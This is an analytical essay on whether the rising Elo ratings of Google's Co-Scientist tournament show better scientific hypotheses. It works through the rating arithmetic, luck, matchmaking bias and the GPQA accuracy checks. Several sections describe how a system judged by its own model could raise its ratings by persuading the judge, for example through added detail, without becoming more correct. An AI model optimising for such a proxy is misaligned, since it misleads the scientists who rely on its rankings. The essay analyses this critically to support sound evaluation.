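# Do rising tournament ratings show that an AI system's hypotheses are getting better?

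## The tournament, the rating and the claim made from them

Some AI systems now write scientific hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a text that proposes an answer to a research question, often with a plan for an experiment to test it. A system can write hundreds of hypotheses much faster than scientists can test them, so it needs a way to choose which ones deserve a scientist's attention. One way is a tournament, in which a language model repeatedly compares two hypotheses and picks the better one. A formula from competitive chess turns the wins and losses into a number for each hypothesis, called its Elo rating.

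Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) described Google's Co-Scientist in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, and *Nature* published their revised account on 19 May 2026. On the same day, Google DeepMind announced in *Co-Scientist* (2026) that individual researchers would get access to the system. Gottweis and colleagues report that the ratings of the system's best hypotheses keep rising as it uses more test-time compute, which is the computing a trained model does while working on a task. They interpret the rise as "improving hypothesis quality". Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) used a narrower phrase, "self-rated quality", in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, the announcement that accompanied the first version. They also noted under one chart that the rating is not based on an independent ground truth.

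A rise in the system's ratings of its own hypotheses shows that the hypotheses are getting better only if many assumptions hold. To identify those assumptions, we need to know how the system produces its ratings and what it does with them.

### One run, from research goal to ranked list

Co-Scientist consists of several programs, which its designers call agents. In the published experiments, every agent is the same language model, Gemini 2.0, with different instructions. A supervising program assigns their tasks.

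A run begins when a scientist types in a research goal. Gottweis and colleagues give a worked example about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease in which motor neurons die. The scientist asks for a feasible experiment and a new hypothesis about a cause of ALS that involves the nuclear pore, the channel through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. The system condenses this request into a short configuration with two attributes, novelty and feasibility, and two constraints, that the hypothesis should be correct and that it should be new. The system later compares hypotheses by these criteria.

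The Generation agent then searches the web, reads articles and writes a first batch of hypotheses. Some come from a scripted debate in which the model plays several experts in turn. In the ALS example, one hypothesis is that stress in the cell attaches chemical tags to two pore proteins, Nup98 and Nup62, which then hold on to a third protein, TDP-43, and so disrupt traffic through the pore. Researchers know that TDP-43 is out of place in most ALS patients' neurons. The proposed test uses motor neurons grown from patients' stem cells.

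The Reflection agent then acts as a peer reviewer. It first reviews hypotheses quickly, without web access, to discard the obviously flawed ones, then reviews the rest at length with a literature search. A further review splits the hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one. For the pore hypothesis, the agent judged the link between stress and tagged pore proteins to be new, but criticized the text for not explaining why motor neurons in particular should suffer. To test the effect of search, Gottweis and colleagues gave the reviewer ideas from published papers, so none were novel. It gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

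The Ranking agent runs the tournament of reviewed hypotheses, in which each match compares two of them. The agent pairs hypotheses on similar topics more often than unrelated ones, and it puts new or highly ranked hypotheses in more matches than the rest.

The Evolution agent fetches the five top-ranked hypotheses and writes new ones from them, by combining two, by simplifying one so that it is easier to test, or by using several as inspiration for something different. It never edits an existing hypothesis. The new ones go through review like any other and have to win their own matches, which, as Gottweis and colleagues point out, protects a good hypothesis from a bad revision. In their pseudocode, this step starts when "hypothesis quality has stopped improving", and the comment above that condition reads "If scores are stable". The designers treat the two as the same condition. That is reasonable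 in software that has no other measure of quality, but it assumes that ratings track quality, which is what a reader of the rating curves would want to check.

Last, the Meta-review agent collects the reviews and match transcripts, identifies recurring complaints, and writes them up as advice, which the system appends to the prompts of all the other agents. In the ALS run, the advice was that future hypotheses should name specific molecules, explain why motor neurons are vulnerable, and show that the proposed mechanism causes the disease rather than results from it. The model's weights stay fixed, so whatever the system learns during a run is held in its prompts and stored texts. Gottweis and colleagues add that the Generation agent uses the advice selectively to avoid over-fitting to the critics.

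The run stops when the number of hypotheses, or of matches per hypothesis, reaches a preset limit. The scientist receives a ranked list and an overview the system writes from the top ten hypotheses. In the leukaemia study that Gottweis and colleagues report, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours going through the results.

The match verdicts therefore determine which hypotheses become parents of new ones, and they shape the advice that every agent reads. This is a closed loop, meaning that a model's own verdicts guide what it writes next and no new experimental result comes in. Published findings still enter through the search, and a scientist may add reviews or rival hypotheses of her own. The loop can also be opened to experiments. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected Co-Scientist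 to a semi-automated reactor for making materials. But the reported rise in ratings comes from the version without a laboratory attached.

### How a match changes a rating

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised his system to predict the results of chess games. Each player carries a number, R. When A meets B, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

With equal ratings, E is 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. After the match, the actual score S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the new rating is

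R' = R + K(S − E)

where K is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating.

Every new hypothesis in Co-Scientist enters at 1200. If a new hypothesis, A, meets an established one, B, rated 1350, the exponent is 150/400, or 0.375, and 10 to that power is about 2.37. A's expected score is therefore 1/3.37, or roughly 0.30. With K set to 32, a common value in chess, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.30), or about 22.5 points, if the judge prefers it. A then rises to 1222.5 and B falls to 1327.5. If the judge prefers B, as expected, A loses only about 9.5 points and drops to 1190.5, while B rises to 1359.5. Upsets therefore move ratings more than expected results do, and over many matches the rating differences settle near values that predict which hypothesis beats which.

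In these formulas, only the differences between ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every hypothesis's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating of 1400 can't be interpreted without knowing which other hypotheses were in the tournament. When both sides have the same K, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so a match doesn't change the total. The starting rating is a convention. A hypothesis may be rated 1200 because it wins half its matches against average opponents or because it has not played yet.

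Gottweis and colleagues give the starting value, but their pseudocode includes no value for K, only an instruction to calculate new ratings from the outcome. With K at 16, the upset above would have been worth about 11 points instead of 22.5, and a strong newcomer would need more matches to rise well above 1200. Without K and the number of matches, someone who sees a rating climb by 200 points over a run cannot tell how many verdicts produced the increase.

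Elo's method also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A should beat C even more often. This assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings carry no information. Hypotheses could behave a little like that if a bold one beats a cautious one on novelty, the cautious one beats a vague one on testability, and the vague one beats the bold one because it contains fewer claims to attack. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge the limitation but still call the rating "a good proxy for relative ranking". The rating stands in for the order in which the judge would place the hypotheses, and that order stands in for their quality. The quoted remark applies only to the first substitution.

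### What the judge reads

The judge is the language model that decides a match. In Co-Scientist, the judge is Gemini 2.0, which also wrote and reviewed the hypotheses. The judge's "preference" here means only the pattern of its verdicts.

Gottweis and colleagues publish two prompts for the judge. The shorter one, used for lower-ranked hypotheses, contains the research goal, the criteria from the configuration, the two hypotheses and the Reflection agent's review of each. The judge must reason briefly and then choose 1 or 2. The designers instruct it to ignore any numerical scores in the reviews, since scores from different reviews may not be comparable, but it still sees the praise and the complaints. A mistake in a review can therefore affect the verdict.

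For matches between top-ranked hypotheses, the designers use a longer prompt that has the model simulate a panel of experts, who argue for three to five turns, or ten at most, and then choose. The panel is told to assume that only one of the two ideas can go ahead. It considers five criteria, with no weights attached: potential correctness, practical usefulness, sufficiency of detail, novelty, and the desirability of carrying out the idea.

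Debate does reduce the effect of presentation order on verdicts. When Gottweis and colleagues ran 2,000 pairs of hypotheses in both orders, Gemini 2.0 Flash with the short prompt tended to pick whichever came second. The debate prompt almost removed this bias. Removing it makes the ratings less noisy and the verdicts more consistent, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

The ALS example includes an abbreviated match that shows roughly what a verdict contains. The pore hypothesis is compared with a rival hypothesis that the cell's integrated stress response, usually regarded as a reaction to damage, triggers the disease. One simulated expert questions whether TDP-43 stuck at the pore differs from the misplaced TDP-43 that others have studied at length. Another finds the rival bold but short of evidence. The rival is described as "high-risk, high-reward", and the panel chooses the pore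 hypothesis because it is more focused, the experiments are standard and the necessary antibodies are on sale.

These are sensible reasons, and a human grant panel might well have given the same ones, but they are mostly reasons to test the pore hypothesis first. The match could not settle whether stress tags Nup98 in the neurons of people with ALS, because neither side had an experimental result that bore on the question. According to the full review, written earlier in the same run, the crucial interaction between the tagged proteins and TDP-43 was possible, but there was no direct evidence for it.

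### The comparison with board games

Google DeepMind says that the tournament draws on principles from AlphaGo and AlphaStar, the company's programs for the board game Go and the video game *StarCraft II*, with scientific debates in place of games. In games, ratings ordinarily rise with more computing, and people take the rise to mean that the program plays better.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) shows clearly how ratings rise with training compute in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. He saved snapshots of the networks during training and had them play one another, with 1,024 games for each pair. Over the range in which more compute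 helped, ratings rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two games in three.

That figure is for training, but test-time compute also helped. Before each move the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and the same trained network's rating rose when Jones enlarged the tree from a single position up to 512. The two kinds of compute were partly interchangeable. With ten times more training compute, the program needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play at the same strength. If Co-Scientist's ratings rise with test-time compute, they follow the same pattern as ratings in Hex.

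In Hex the rules decide the winner, whereas in a tournament of hypotheses a model's opinion does. A Hex player wins by joining their two sides of the board with a chain of tokens. Winning is also all we want from a Hex player, so the rating doesn't have to stand in for any other quality. Jones could also use a program called MoHex as a fixed point, because it plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine. By setting its rating to zero, he could measure how far any network was from perfect play. A tournament of hypotheses has no such fixed point, because it contains no hypothesis that anyone knows to be true.

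In a toy model Jones mentions, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins two times in three, almost exactly the figure for Hex. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence, but suggests that a stronger player may simply have a larger pool of strategies to pick from. Something similar could happen in Co-Scientist, where more compute means more hypotheses and so a better chance that one of them stands out. But a hypothesis stands out in the tournament when its text persuades the judge, whereas a Hex strategy has to win games. Whether the winning text is also the better hypothesis depends entirely on the judge.

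### The inference in four premises

Inferring better hypotheses from rising ratings requires the following steps, which Gottweis and colleagues do not set out as a formal argument.

Premise 1: The ratings of the best hypotheses rise as the system spends more test-time compute.

Premise 2: The rise reflects the judge's preference for the later hypotheses, and is not a product of the arithmetic of rating.

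Premise 3: The judge's preference tracks quality.

Premise 4: The preference still tracks quality when the system selects and rewrites hypotheses by that same preference.

Conclusion: With more test-time compute, the system's hypotheses get better.

Premise 1 is an observation, which Gottweis and colleagues support with rating curves for a set of research goals that experts wrote. Premise 2 matters because the best rating in a field depends on how many contestants there are and how much they have played, as well as on how good they are. If all the hypotheses were equally good, some would still win more matches by luck, and the top rating among 200 would usually be higher than the top rating among 20.

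Premise 3 can hold for one meaning of "quality" and fail for another, since the word may mean truth, novelty, impact or testability. A competent reader can largely judge testability from the text by checking whether a proposal names its cells, measurements and controls. Novelty also depends on the existing literature, and a search can partly check it. Truth and impact depend on facts that are not in the text or, in the interesting cases, in the literature, so a language model would probably judge them less well, as would a person. Gottweis and colleagues offer support for the premise, chiefly a comparison on exam questions with known answers, where higher-rated answers were more often correct.

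Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook because it sounds like Premise 3. The advice from the ALS run shows why it is separate. Reviewers kept complaining of vagueness, so the system told its agents to name specific molecules. Hypotheses that follow this advice should do better with a judge that looks for detail, and they will also be easier to test, which is a real gain. But the claim that stress alters Nup98 and Nup62 cannot be more probable than the claim that it alters some pore protein, since the first implies the second. A rewrite that only adds detail can therefore raise a hypothesis's rating while making it less likely to be true. In first drafts, detail may well go with careful thought, and so with truth, but there is less reason to expect this once the system asks for detail in every draft.

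How much the rating curves support the claim depends on what counts as evidence. An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The first probability divided by the second measures the strength of the evidence. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the odds after the observation. If the observation is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

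Co-Scientist's designers, Gottweis and colleagues, apply this rule in one of their prompts for the Reflection agent. They instruct the model to label a hypothesis "neutral" if an article's observations would be expected regardless of the hypothesis and do not disprove it. The tournament does not include this check. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) presents a system that picks experiments by how much they would reveal about competing mechanisms. It classes Co-Scientist among systems whose hypotheses are "adjudicated by LLM judgement rather than a posterior". A posterior is the probability of a claim given the evidence. An Elo rating predicts the probability that a hypothesis will win its next match, not the probability that it is true.

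The same rule applies to the claim that the hypotheses are improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rising curve has a 95 per cent chance of appearing if the hypotheses get truer over a run, and a 30 per cent chance if they do not. Someone who was 50 per cent confident of improvement before seeing the curve should then be about 76 per cent confident. If the chance of a rising curve without improvement were 90 per cent instead, the same curve should raise their confidence only to about 51 per cent. The curve's steepness and the system's running time are the same in both cases, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from how likely the tournament was to produce such a curve without improvement.

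## What a rising rating curve measures

How likely a tournament is to produce a rising curve when the hypotheses are not improving depends on what the points on the curve represent. The broadest evidence of rising ratings comes from 203 research goals. For each goal, Gottweis and colleagues split the system's hypotheses into ten successive time buckets according to when it wrote them. They took the highest rating and the average of the ten highest ratings from each bucket, then averaged both figures over the 203 goals. This gives two curves of ten points each, and both rise.

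A second, smaller set of 15 goals came from experts in biomedicine, who also wrote "best guess" answers. Gottweis and colleagues added these guesses and answers from five other language models to the comparison, and Co-Scientist's ratings rose above those of all the others. They found no sign of its ratings leveling off while the system was still working.

### Position in a run is not quite the same as compute

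Gottweis and colleagues present these results as an effect of test-time compute, which may suggest an experiment where the system works on the same goal for one hour, ten hours and a hundred hours, and the winners of the three runs are compared. Researchers measure scaling in roughly this way elsewhere. Jones's Hex networks, for example, were separate players with known amounts of training. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) applies a similar design to programs that learn single-player tasks. It simulates a tournament between every pair of trained programs and subtracts the rating of a program that acts at random, so each rating measures how far a program is above random behaviour. It then fits a line to the best rating reached at each known amount of training compute.

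The horizontal axis of the Co-Scientist curves shows position within a run. The first point covers the hypotheses the system wrote early and the tenth covers those it wrote last, all in the same tournament. If runs differed in length, the tenth point combines hypotheses produced with very different amounts of computing.

Position in a run is a fair substitute for compute, up to the length of the runs that took place, provided that the supervising program does not plan its work around the expected end. The system works in sequence, so a run stopped three tenths of the way through would have contained only the first three buckets. The curve can't show what a run ten times as long would produce. It also describes something slightly different from what a scientist receives, which is a list of the best hypotheses from the whole run, including early ones.

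The absence of saturation also needs to be interpreted with care, because ten data points over a narrow range of compute are too few to tell slow growth from the approach to a limit. If the buckets divide the compute evenly, the system has used about a tenth of it by the end of the first bucket, so the entire axis covers a tenfold increase. In Hex, each doubling of training compute added about the same number of rating points. A curve that followed this pattern would make 30 per cent of its total rise between the first bucket and the second, and less than 5 per cent between the ninth and the tenth. It would appear to be flattening even though it had no ceiling.

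*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that Elo is a logarithmic version of Bradley-Terry strength, where a competitor of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). Every 400 Elo points multiply strength by ten, and neither measure has an upper limit. The paper gives the example of chess engines, which have long been able to beat any human but may keep improving over many orders of magnitude of compute. A hypothesis's chance of being true cannot exceed 1, so ratings can keep rising long after that chance has stopped increasing.

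### How far ratings spread by luck

If all the hypotheses in a tournament are equally good and the judge decides every match by flipping a coin, the ratings will still spread out. How far they spread can be calculated and depends on K, which is again set to 32 here as an illustration.

Let x be the distance of a hypothesis's rating from the average of 1200, and y the same distance for its opponent. As long as the two ratings are fairly close, the expected score is nearly a straight line:

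E ≈ 1/2 + (ln 10 / 1600)(x − y)

The coin makes the actual score either 1 or 0, which is 1/2 plus or minus 1/2. Putting both into the rule for updating ratings gives

x' ≈ x − c(x − y) ± K/2, where c = K ln 10 / 1600

When K is 32, c is about 0.046. The last term is luck, which moves the rating 16 points up or down. The middle term corrects for earlier luck. A hypothesis rated above its opponent by luck gains less from a win than it loses from a defeat, so each match removes, on average, 4.6 per cent of its lead.

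Now let V be the variance of the ratings, which is their average squared distance from 1200. Luck adds (K/2)², or 256, to the variance with every match a hypothesis plays. The correction removes about 2cV, if we ignore the much smaller terms in c². The spread stops growing when the two are equal:

2cV = K²/4, and therefore V = K²/8c = 200K / ln 10

For K = 32, this gives a variance of about 2,780 and a standard deviation of about 53 points. About two thirds of these identical hypotheses would be rated between 1147 and 1253, and a few would be well outside that range.

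The curves track the highest-rated hypotheses, so they depend more on extreme ratings than on typical ones. If ratings are normally distributed, the highest of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 is 2.51 above, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24 above.

| Equally good hypotheses in the pool | Expected rating of the best | Expected average of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
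| 10 | 1281 | 1200 |
| 100 | 1332 | 1291 |
| 1,000 | 1371 | 1339 |

The best rating therefore climbs by 90 points as the pool grows from 10 to 1,000, although no hypothesis is better than any other. The average of the top ten climbs even more over the same range, because the top ten of a pool of ten is the whole pool. A smaller K reduces these effects but does not eliminate them. With K at 16, the standard deviation is about 37 points and the best rating climbs by about 63.

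The ratings also spread out gradually. After one match each, the hypotheses are rated either 1184 or 1216. After five matches each, the standard deviation is about 33 points, and after twenty it is about 49.

### What the buckets remove and what they leave

If Gottweis and colleagues had plotted the best rating reached so far in each run, the growing pool alone would have made the curve rise. They sensibly guarded against this by dividing the hypotheses into buckets. If every bucket in a run holds the same number of hypotheses, say 20, luck raises the best rating in each bucket by the same amount, other things being equal, so the curve stays flat unless something else moves it.

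The bucket sizes are not stated, so it is unclear whether the buckets hold equal numbers of hypotheses. The description could mean ten groups of equal size, in order of writing, or ten periods of equal length. With equal periods, the number of hypotheses in a bucket depends on how fast the system was writing at the time. If it wrote 10 in the first period and 100 in the last, luck alone would raise the best rating by about 51 points and the top-ten average by about 91. The bias could equally run the other way. As the pool grows, the system may have more matches to judge and less time to write, so later periods would contain fewer hypotheses and the reported rise would understate the real one.

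Averaging over 203 goals also reduces the effect of random variation between runs. In a single run, the best rating in a bucket of 20 equally good hypotheses would differ from its expected value by about 28 points. Averaged over all the goals, that error shrinks to about 2 points, so a steady rise over ten buckets is very unlikely to be random. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every run in the same direction, and several such biases are possible even when the buckets are the same size.

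The number of matches played affects the highest rating in a bucket. Hypotheses from the first bucket can play throughout the run, while those from the last may play only a few matches. With fewer matches, ratings spread less, so the highest rating tends to be lower. In a bucket of 20 equally good hypotheses, it would be about 1261 after five matches each and about 1291 after twenty. If later hypotheses play fewer matches, this effect works against the reported rise. But Co-Scientist gives extra matches to new and highly ranked hypotheses, which could cancel or reverse the effect. We can't tell whether it does without the match counts.

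The choice of opponents can favour late hypotheses more directly. The Evolution agent works from the current leaders and the Ranking agent favours pairs on similar topics, so a new hypothesis is likely to meet its own parent early. Suppose again that all hypotheses are equal, and that the parent is rated 1332 because it was the luckiest of 100, while the new hypothesis enters at 1200. Under the formula, the new hypothesis has an expected score of 0.32, but it actually averages 0.5 because each match is a coin flip. It therefore gains nearly 6 points per match on average, and five matches against the same parent would bring it about 25 points. It would lose them again if it played enough later matches against a wider field. The earliest hypotheses don't get this advantage because there were no leaders to make them from, so the bias raises the later part of the curve.

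Pairing by topic can also make ratings less comparable across topics. If hypotheses from two groups are never compared with each other, each group's average rating stays at 1200, even if the judge would prefer every hypothesis in one group to every hypothesis in the other. A few matches between the groups are enough in principle to put them on a common scale, but the ratings then need many more matches to settle. If the system moves to new topics late in a run, some of the difference between early and late ratings may reflect which groups the hypotheses were in.

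Finally, the order of the matches matters when a program updates ratings one match at a time, as *SciArena* (2025) warns in describing a platform that rates language models on questions about scientific literature. A hypothesis that plays six matches against opponents held at 1200 finishes at 1194 if it wins the first three and loses the rest, but at 1206 if the defeats come first, because later results count for more. The effect is small, and a standard way to avoid it is to wait until all the matches are over and then find the Bradley-Terry strengths that best fit every result at once. This would also make K irrelevant.

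### What the judge's verdicts do show

With K near 32, most of these effects amount to tens of points. They could account for a rise of 50 points but not easily for one of several hundred, at least when the hypotheses play many matches against varied opponents.

The judge is also likely to prefer later hypotheses because the system builds on earlier winners and follows advice drawn from earlier verdicts. A match between hypotheses with the same K leaves their total rating unchanged, so the average stays at 1200, and later hypotheses can average above 1200 only if earlier ones average below it. In a connected tournament, where a chain of matches links any two hypotheses, that pattern normally means that the judge favours the later ones, either directly or through common opponents.

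Premise 2 is therefore probably true, and most of the rise probably reflects a real preference of the judge. A simple check would be to take the best hypothesis from the first bucket and the best from the last for each goal, have the judge compare them in both orders, and report how often the later one wins. With 203 goals, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points, so a result of 75 per cent would leave little doubt about the premise. This percentage would also be easier to interpret than a rating, because it doesn't depend on K, the matchmaking or the size of the pool.

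Someone with the scheduling code could run another check without a language model by entering several hundred blank entries, deciding every match at random, and plotting the resulting ratings in the same ten buckets. Any slope in that plot would come from arithmetic and matchmaking, and one could subtract it from the slope of the published curve.

### Other models and experts in the same tournament

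The tests on the 15 expert-written goals, unlike those on the 203, include texts from outside the system. When Co-Scientist's late hypotheses are rated only against its early ones, a rise could mean that the early ones were poor. Answers from other sources give the scale some fixed points of comparison. The five other models were two Gemini models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high, and DeepSeek's R1. All were strong reasoning systems when Gottweis and colleagues first reported the comparison in early 2025, though much more capable models have since replaced them.

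Co-Scientist's hypotheses came out of the whole loop of matches, rewriting and advice, and the curve shows the best of them. The other models and the experts answered the question without any of that feedback. The experts also gave best guesses rather than worked-out research proposals, which matters because the judge's criteria include "sufficiency of detail".

Choosing the best of many hypotheses can raise a system's rating considerably, even if its hypotheses are no better on average. If Co-Scientist's hypotheses were no better on average than a single answer from a rival system, but the judge's ratings of individual texts had a standard deviation of 100 points, the best of 100 hypotheses would be rated about 250 points above the rival's average answer. It would beat that answer about four times in five. The rival could achieve the same by writing 100 answers and submitting the one the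 judge ranked first.

The comparison tests whether Co-Scientist, as delivered, produces texts that this judge ranks above single answers from other models. That is a fair basis for choosing a system, because writing many candidates and keeping the best is a legitimate use of test-time compute, and a scientist cares about the final list, not how many drafts lie behind it. But the comparison does not show that the tournament, the reviews and the rewriting contribute more than plain repetition would. Testing that would require giving each rival the same amount of computing, spent on many independent answers, with the judge picking the winner. Gottweis and colleagues note that o3-mini-high and R1 were competitive while using far less computing, which makes the missing comparison more interesting.

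Even with equal budgets, Co-Scientist would still have the second advantage, because the judge that rated its hypotheses had already corrected them over several rounds. A student who has had ten practice papers marked by an examiner will probably do better in that examiner's test than an equally able student who has not, partly from knowing the subject better and partly from knowing the examiner better. The mark does not show how much each contributed. Ratings from a different judge that had no part in the run could at least show how much of the lead remains.

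Gemini 2.0 both writes and judges, so the judge might favour text in the style of its own model family. That bias could help to explain a lead over o1 or R1, but it is a poor explanation for a lead over the two Gemini models.

With only 15 goals, luck also affects the ratings again. If K is 32 and each competitor contributes one answer per goal, chance adds an error of about 14 points to each competitor's average rating and about 19 points to the difference between two competitors. Gaps of less than about 40 points among the five models, or between a model and the experts, would therefore mean little. A system whose rating keeps climbing may well lead by more than that, but the order of the other entrants is less reliable.

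Gottweis and colleagues also gave the system the experts' best guesses to refine, and the ratings rose as it refined them. This is in one way the clearest of the rating results, because the rise can't come from the system fixing its own weak first drafts. The test also resembles how a scientist might use the tool, by typing in an idea and asking for a better version.

A rising rating curve cannot show whether an idea has improved or has only been described more fully. Suppose an expert proposes that a certain protein drives a disease, and the system returns the same proposal with a mechanism, a choice of cells and a list of controls. The judge may reasonably prefer the second text, though the expert may have had most of those details in mind and not written them down. To test for this, someone could expand each best guess to the length and format of a Co-Scientist proposal, without changing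 its central claim, and enter that version in the tournament too. If the expanded guesses were rated as highly as the refined ones, the gain would lie in the presentation. If the refined ones still won, it would be more plausible that the system had changed the science.

### Rating curves from other systems

Like Co-Scientist, the hypothesis system HypoAgents has a rising internal rating. Duan, Tian and colleagues (2025) present it in *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization*. They tested it on 100 research questions taken from high-scoring papers at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Over 12 rounds of revision, the average rating of its hypotheses rose by 116.3 points.

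The system starts with a varied set of hypotheses and gives each a share of belief, based on a language model's scores for novelty, relevance and feasibility. It then searches the literature, asks the model how probable each passage would be if the hypothesis were true, and updates the shares accordingly. Next it rewrites the hypotheses it treats as most uncertain, which are those with shares closest to one half. Because the shares add up to one, each hypothesis in a set of ten starts with about a tenth, and the one closest to one half is the one with the largest share. The system will therefore often rewrite its leading hypothesis, much as Co-Scientist does. One way it rewrites a hypothesis is to add mechanisms and conditions that make it more specific.

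The rating comes from a separate comparison, in which a language model judges the hypotheses against the abstract of the real paper behind the question. This design avoids some of the problems with the Co-Scientist curves. Each rewritten hypothesis replaces its original, so the pool does not grow with each round. The reported figure is the average of all the hypotheses, not the best one, which removes most of the effect of picking lucky winners. The abstract stays fixed. The match verdicts do not decide what gets rewritten, although a language model's opinions still guide the process at every stage. Since ratings rose here too, the rise in Co-Scientist is less likely to be merely a result of how it sets up matches.

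The two curves are not interchangeable, however, because HypoAgents counts rounds of revision rather than computing time, and its run of 12 rounds is short. By the end, the average hypothesis stood 17.8 points above the real abstracts, which corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of matches. If the abstracts' rating is the fixed reference, the hypotheses began about 98 points below it, which corresponds to winning about 36 per cent. The near parity at the end is odd because the abstracts describe finished research, with results that had impressed the conference's reviewers, while nobody had tested the hypotheses. A judge that gave much weight to evidence ought to have clearly favoured the abstracts. The result could mean that the system's ideas about what to try had become as good as those in some of the conference's best papers, or that this judge rates a well-developed proposal about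 as highly as a result.

*OpenDeepThink* (2026) shows how a rating can avoid this ambiguity. The system solves programming problems rather than proposing hypotheses, but it works similarly. A model compares candidate solutions in pairs, and the resulting Bradley-Terry rankings steer several generations of candidates. The published rating, however, is based on whether the system's solutions are accepted, not on those comparisons. It uses 73 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site that gives its problems difficulty ratings. The standard Elo formula treats each problem as an opponent, and the system's rating is the one that best fits which problems it solved, given a loose prior assumption about its level.

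The calculation uses 20 independent attempts at each problem for the first generation, but for the last it uses only the program that the internal ranking placed first, which is either accepted or rejected. If the ranking had come to favour programs that look convincing but do not work, the internal scores could keep rising while this rating fell.

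## Do higher-rated answers turn out to be correct more often?

An outside check like the one OpenDeepThink uses for programs works only where someone already knows the right answers. Gottweis and colleagues ran such a check for Co-Scientist on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. They used the 198 questions in GPQA diamond, its hardest part. The result is their main evidence for Premise 3, that the judge's preference tracks quality. Quality here means whether an answer picks the correct option.

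### The GPQA check

Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal, and the system wrote competing answers and rated them. The researchers checked every answer against the official one. They then pooled the answers to all the questions, grouped them into 50-point ranges of Elo rating (such as 1001 to 1050), and calculated the percentage of correct answers in each range.

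Pooling answers across questions can be misleading because some questions are much harder than others, and their answers may not spread evenly over the buckets. If tournaments on easy questions produced a wider range of ratings, easy questions would supply most of the answers in the top buckets. Accuracy there would then be high even if higher-rated answers to the same question were no more likely to be correct.

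To adjust for this, Gottweis and colleagues had plain Gemini 2.0, without the tournament, answer each question 32 times. The share of correct answers measures how hard the question is for the underlying model. For each bucket, they averaged this share over the questions with answers in it to get a reference accuracy. If a bucket contained answers to two questions, one that plain Gemini got right 90 per cent of the time and one it got right 50 per cent of the time, its reference accuracy would be 70 per cent. If 80 per cent of Co-Scientist's answers in that bucket were correct, those answers would be ten percentage points more accurate than the difficulty of the questions predicts.

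Higher-rated answers were reportedly correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4 per cent of the questions.

In the revised paper, Gottweis and colleagues also ranked each answer against only the other answers to the same question, which greatly reduces the effect of question difficulty. They then calculated the average accuracy at each rank. Higher-ranked answers were again more accurate on average, with both Gemini 2.0 Flash and the later Gemini 2.5 Flash. The lowest ranks exist only for questions with many answers, so the averages there may reflect a different set of questions from those at the top, but this could hardly explain the whole pattern.

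They also looked at individual matches between a correct answer and an incorrect one. In 2,000 matches between answers of any rating, the debate prompt was more accurate than the short prompt with Gemini 2.5 but not with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In 1,800 matches between highly rated answers, it was more accurate with both models. The second result matters because matches near the top determine what a scientist sees.

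So on these questions the ratings do carry information about which answers are correct. It is harder to say how much the tournament adds, because the 78.4 per cent is not compared with the average accuracy of all Co-Scientist's answers, which is what a random choice among them would score, or with the accuracy of a simple vote. If a model gets a four-option question right 60 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other options, the most common of 32 answers will almost always be right, so a vote would find it without a judge. A judge that merely tended to favour the most common answer would also produce ratings that agree with accuracy, but it would fail on the questions the model usually gets wrong, where a good judge would be most useful.

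The check cannot be repeated with current models because GPQA has become too easy for them. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports a score of 96.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 65 per cent for experts with doctorates. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists the test as archived, with several models above 93 per cent. A model that scores 96.3 per cent gets about seven of the 198 questions wrong, so a tournament would have very few wrong answers to rank below right ones.

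### Why agreement between answers says little about compute

The GPQA check compares answers with one another, so it doesn't establish the claim about test-time compute, which is that later answers are better than earlier ones.

Suppose that 60 per cent of a system's answers are correct throughout a run. The judge rates correct answers 100 points above incorrect ones, on average, and also rates detailed answers above brief ones. Late answers are more detailed, which raises their ratings by 150 points. Correct answers then average 1165 early in the run and 1315 late, while incorrect ones average 1065 and 1215. Among both early and late answers, the higher-rated ones are more often correct, as in the GPQA check. The average rating also climbs by 150 points over the run, as in the compute curves, even though accuracy stays at 60 per cent.

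A plot of GPQA accuracy against the time buckets would have tested the claim directly, but the revised paper doesn't include one. Its closest test is an experiment on the Evolution agent, which writes new answers from the leading ones. Gottweis and colleagues took 150 GPQA questions and kept the 134 on which a refined answer finished at the top of the ranking. They then compared the best refined answer with the best answer the system had written directly. Precision, the share of correct answers, was 75.4 per cent for the refined answers and 70.9 per cent for the direct ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from −2 to 11 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either a useful improvement or a slight loss.

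These percentages correspond to 95 correct answers out of 134 before refinement and 101 after, a net gain of six. The width of the interval is consistent with refinement correcting about 13 wrong answers and making about 7 right ones wrong.

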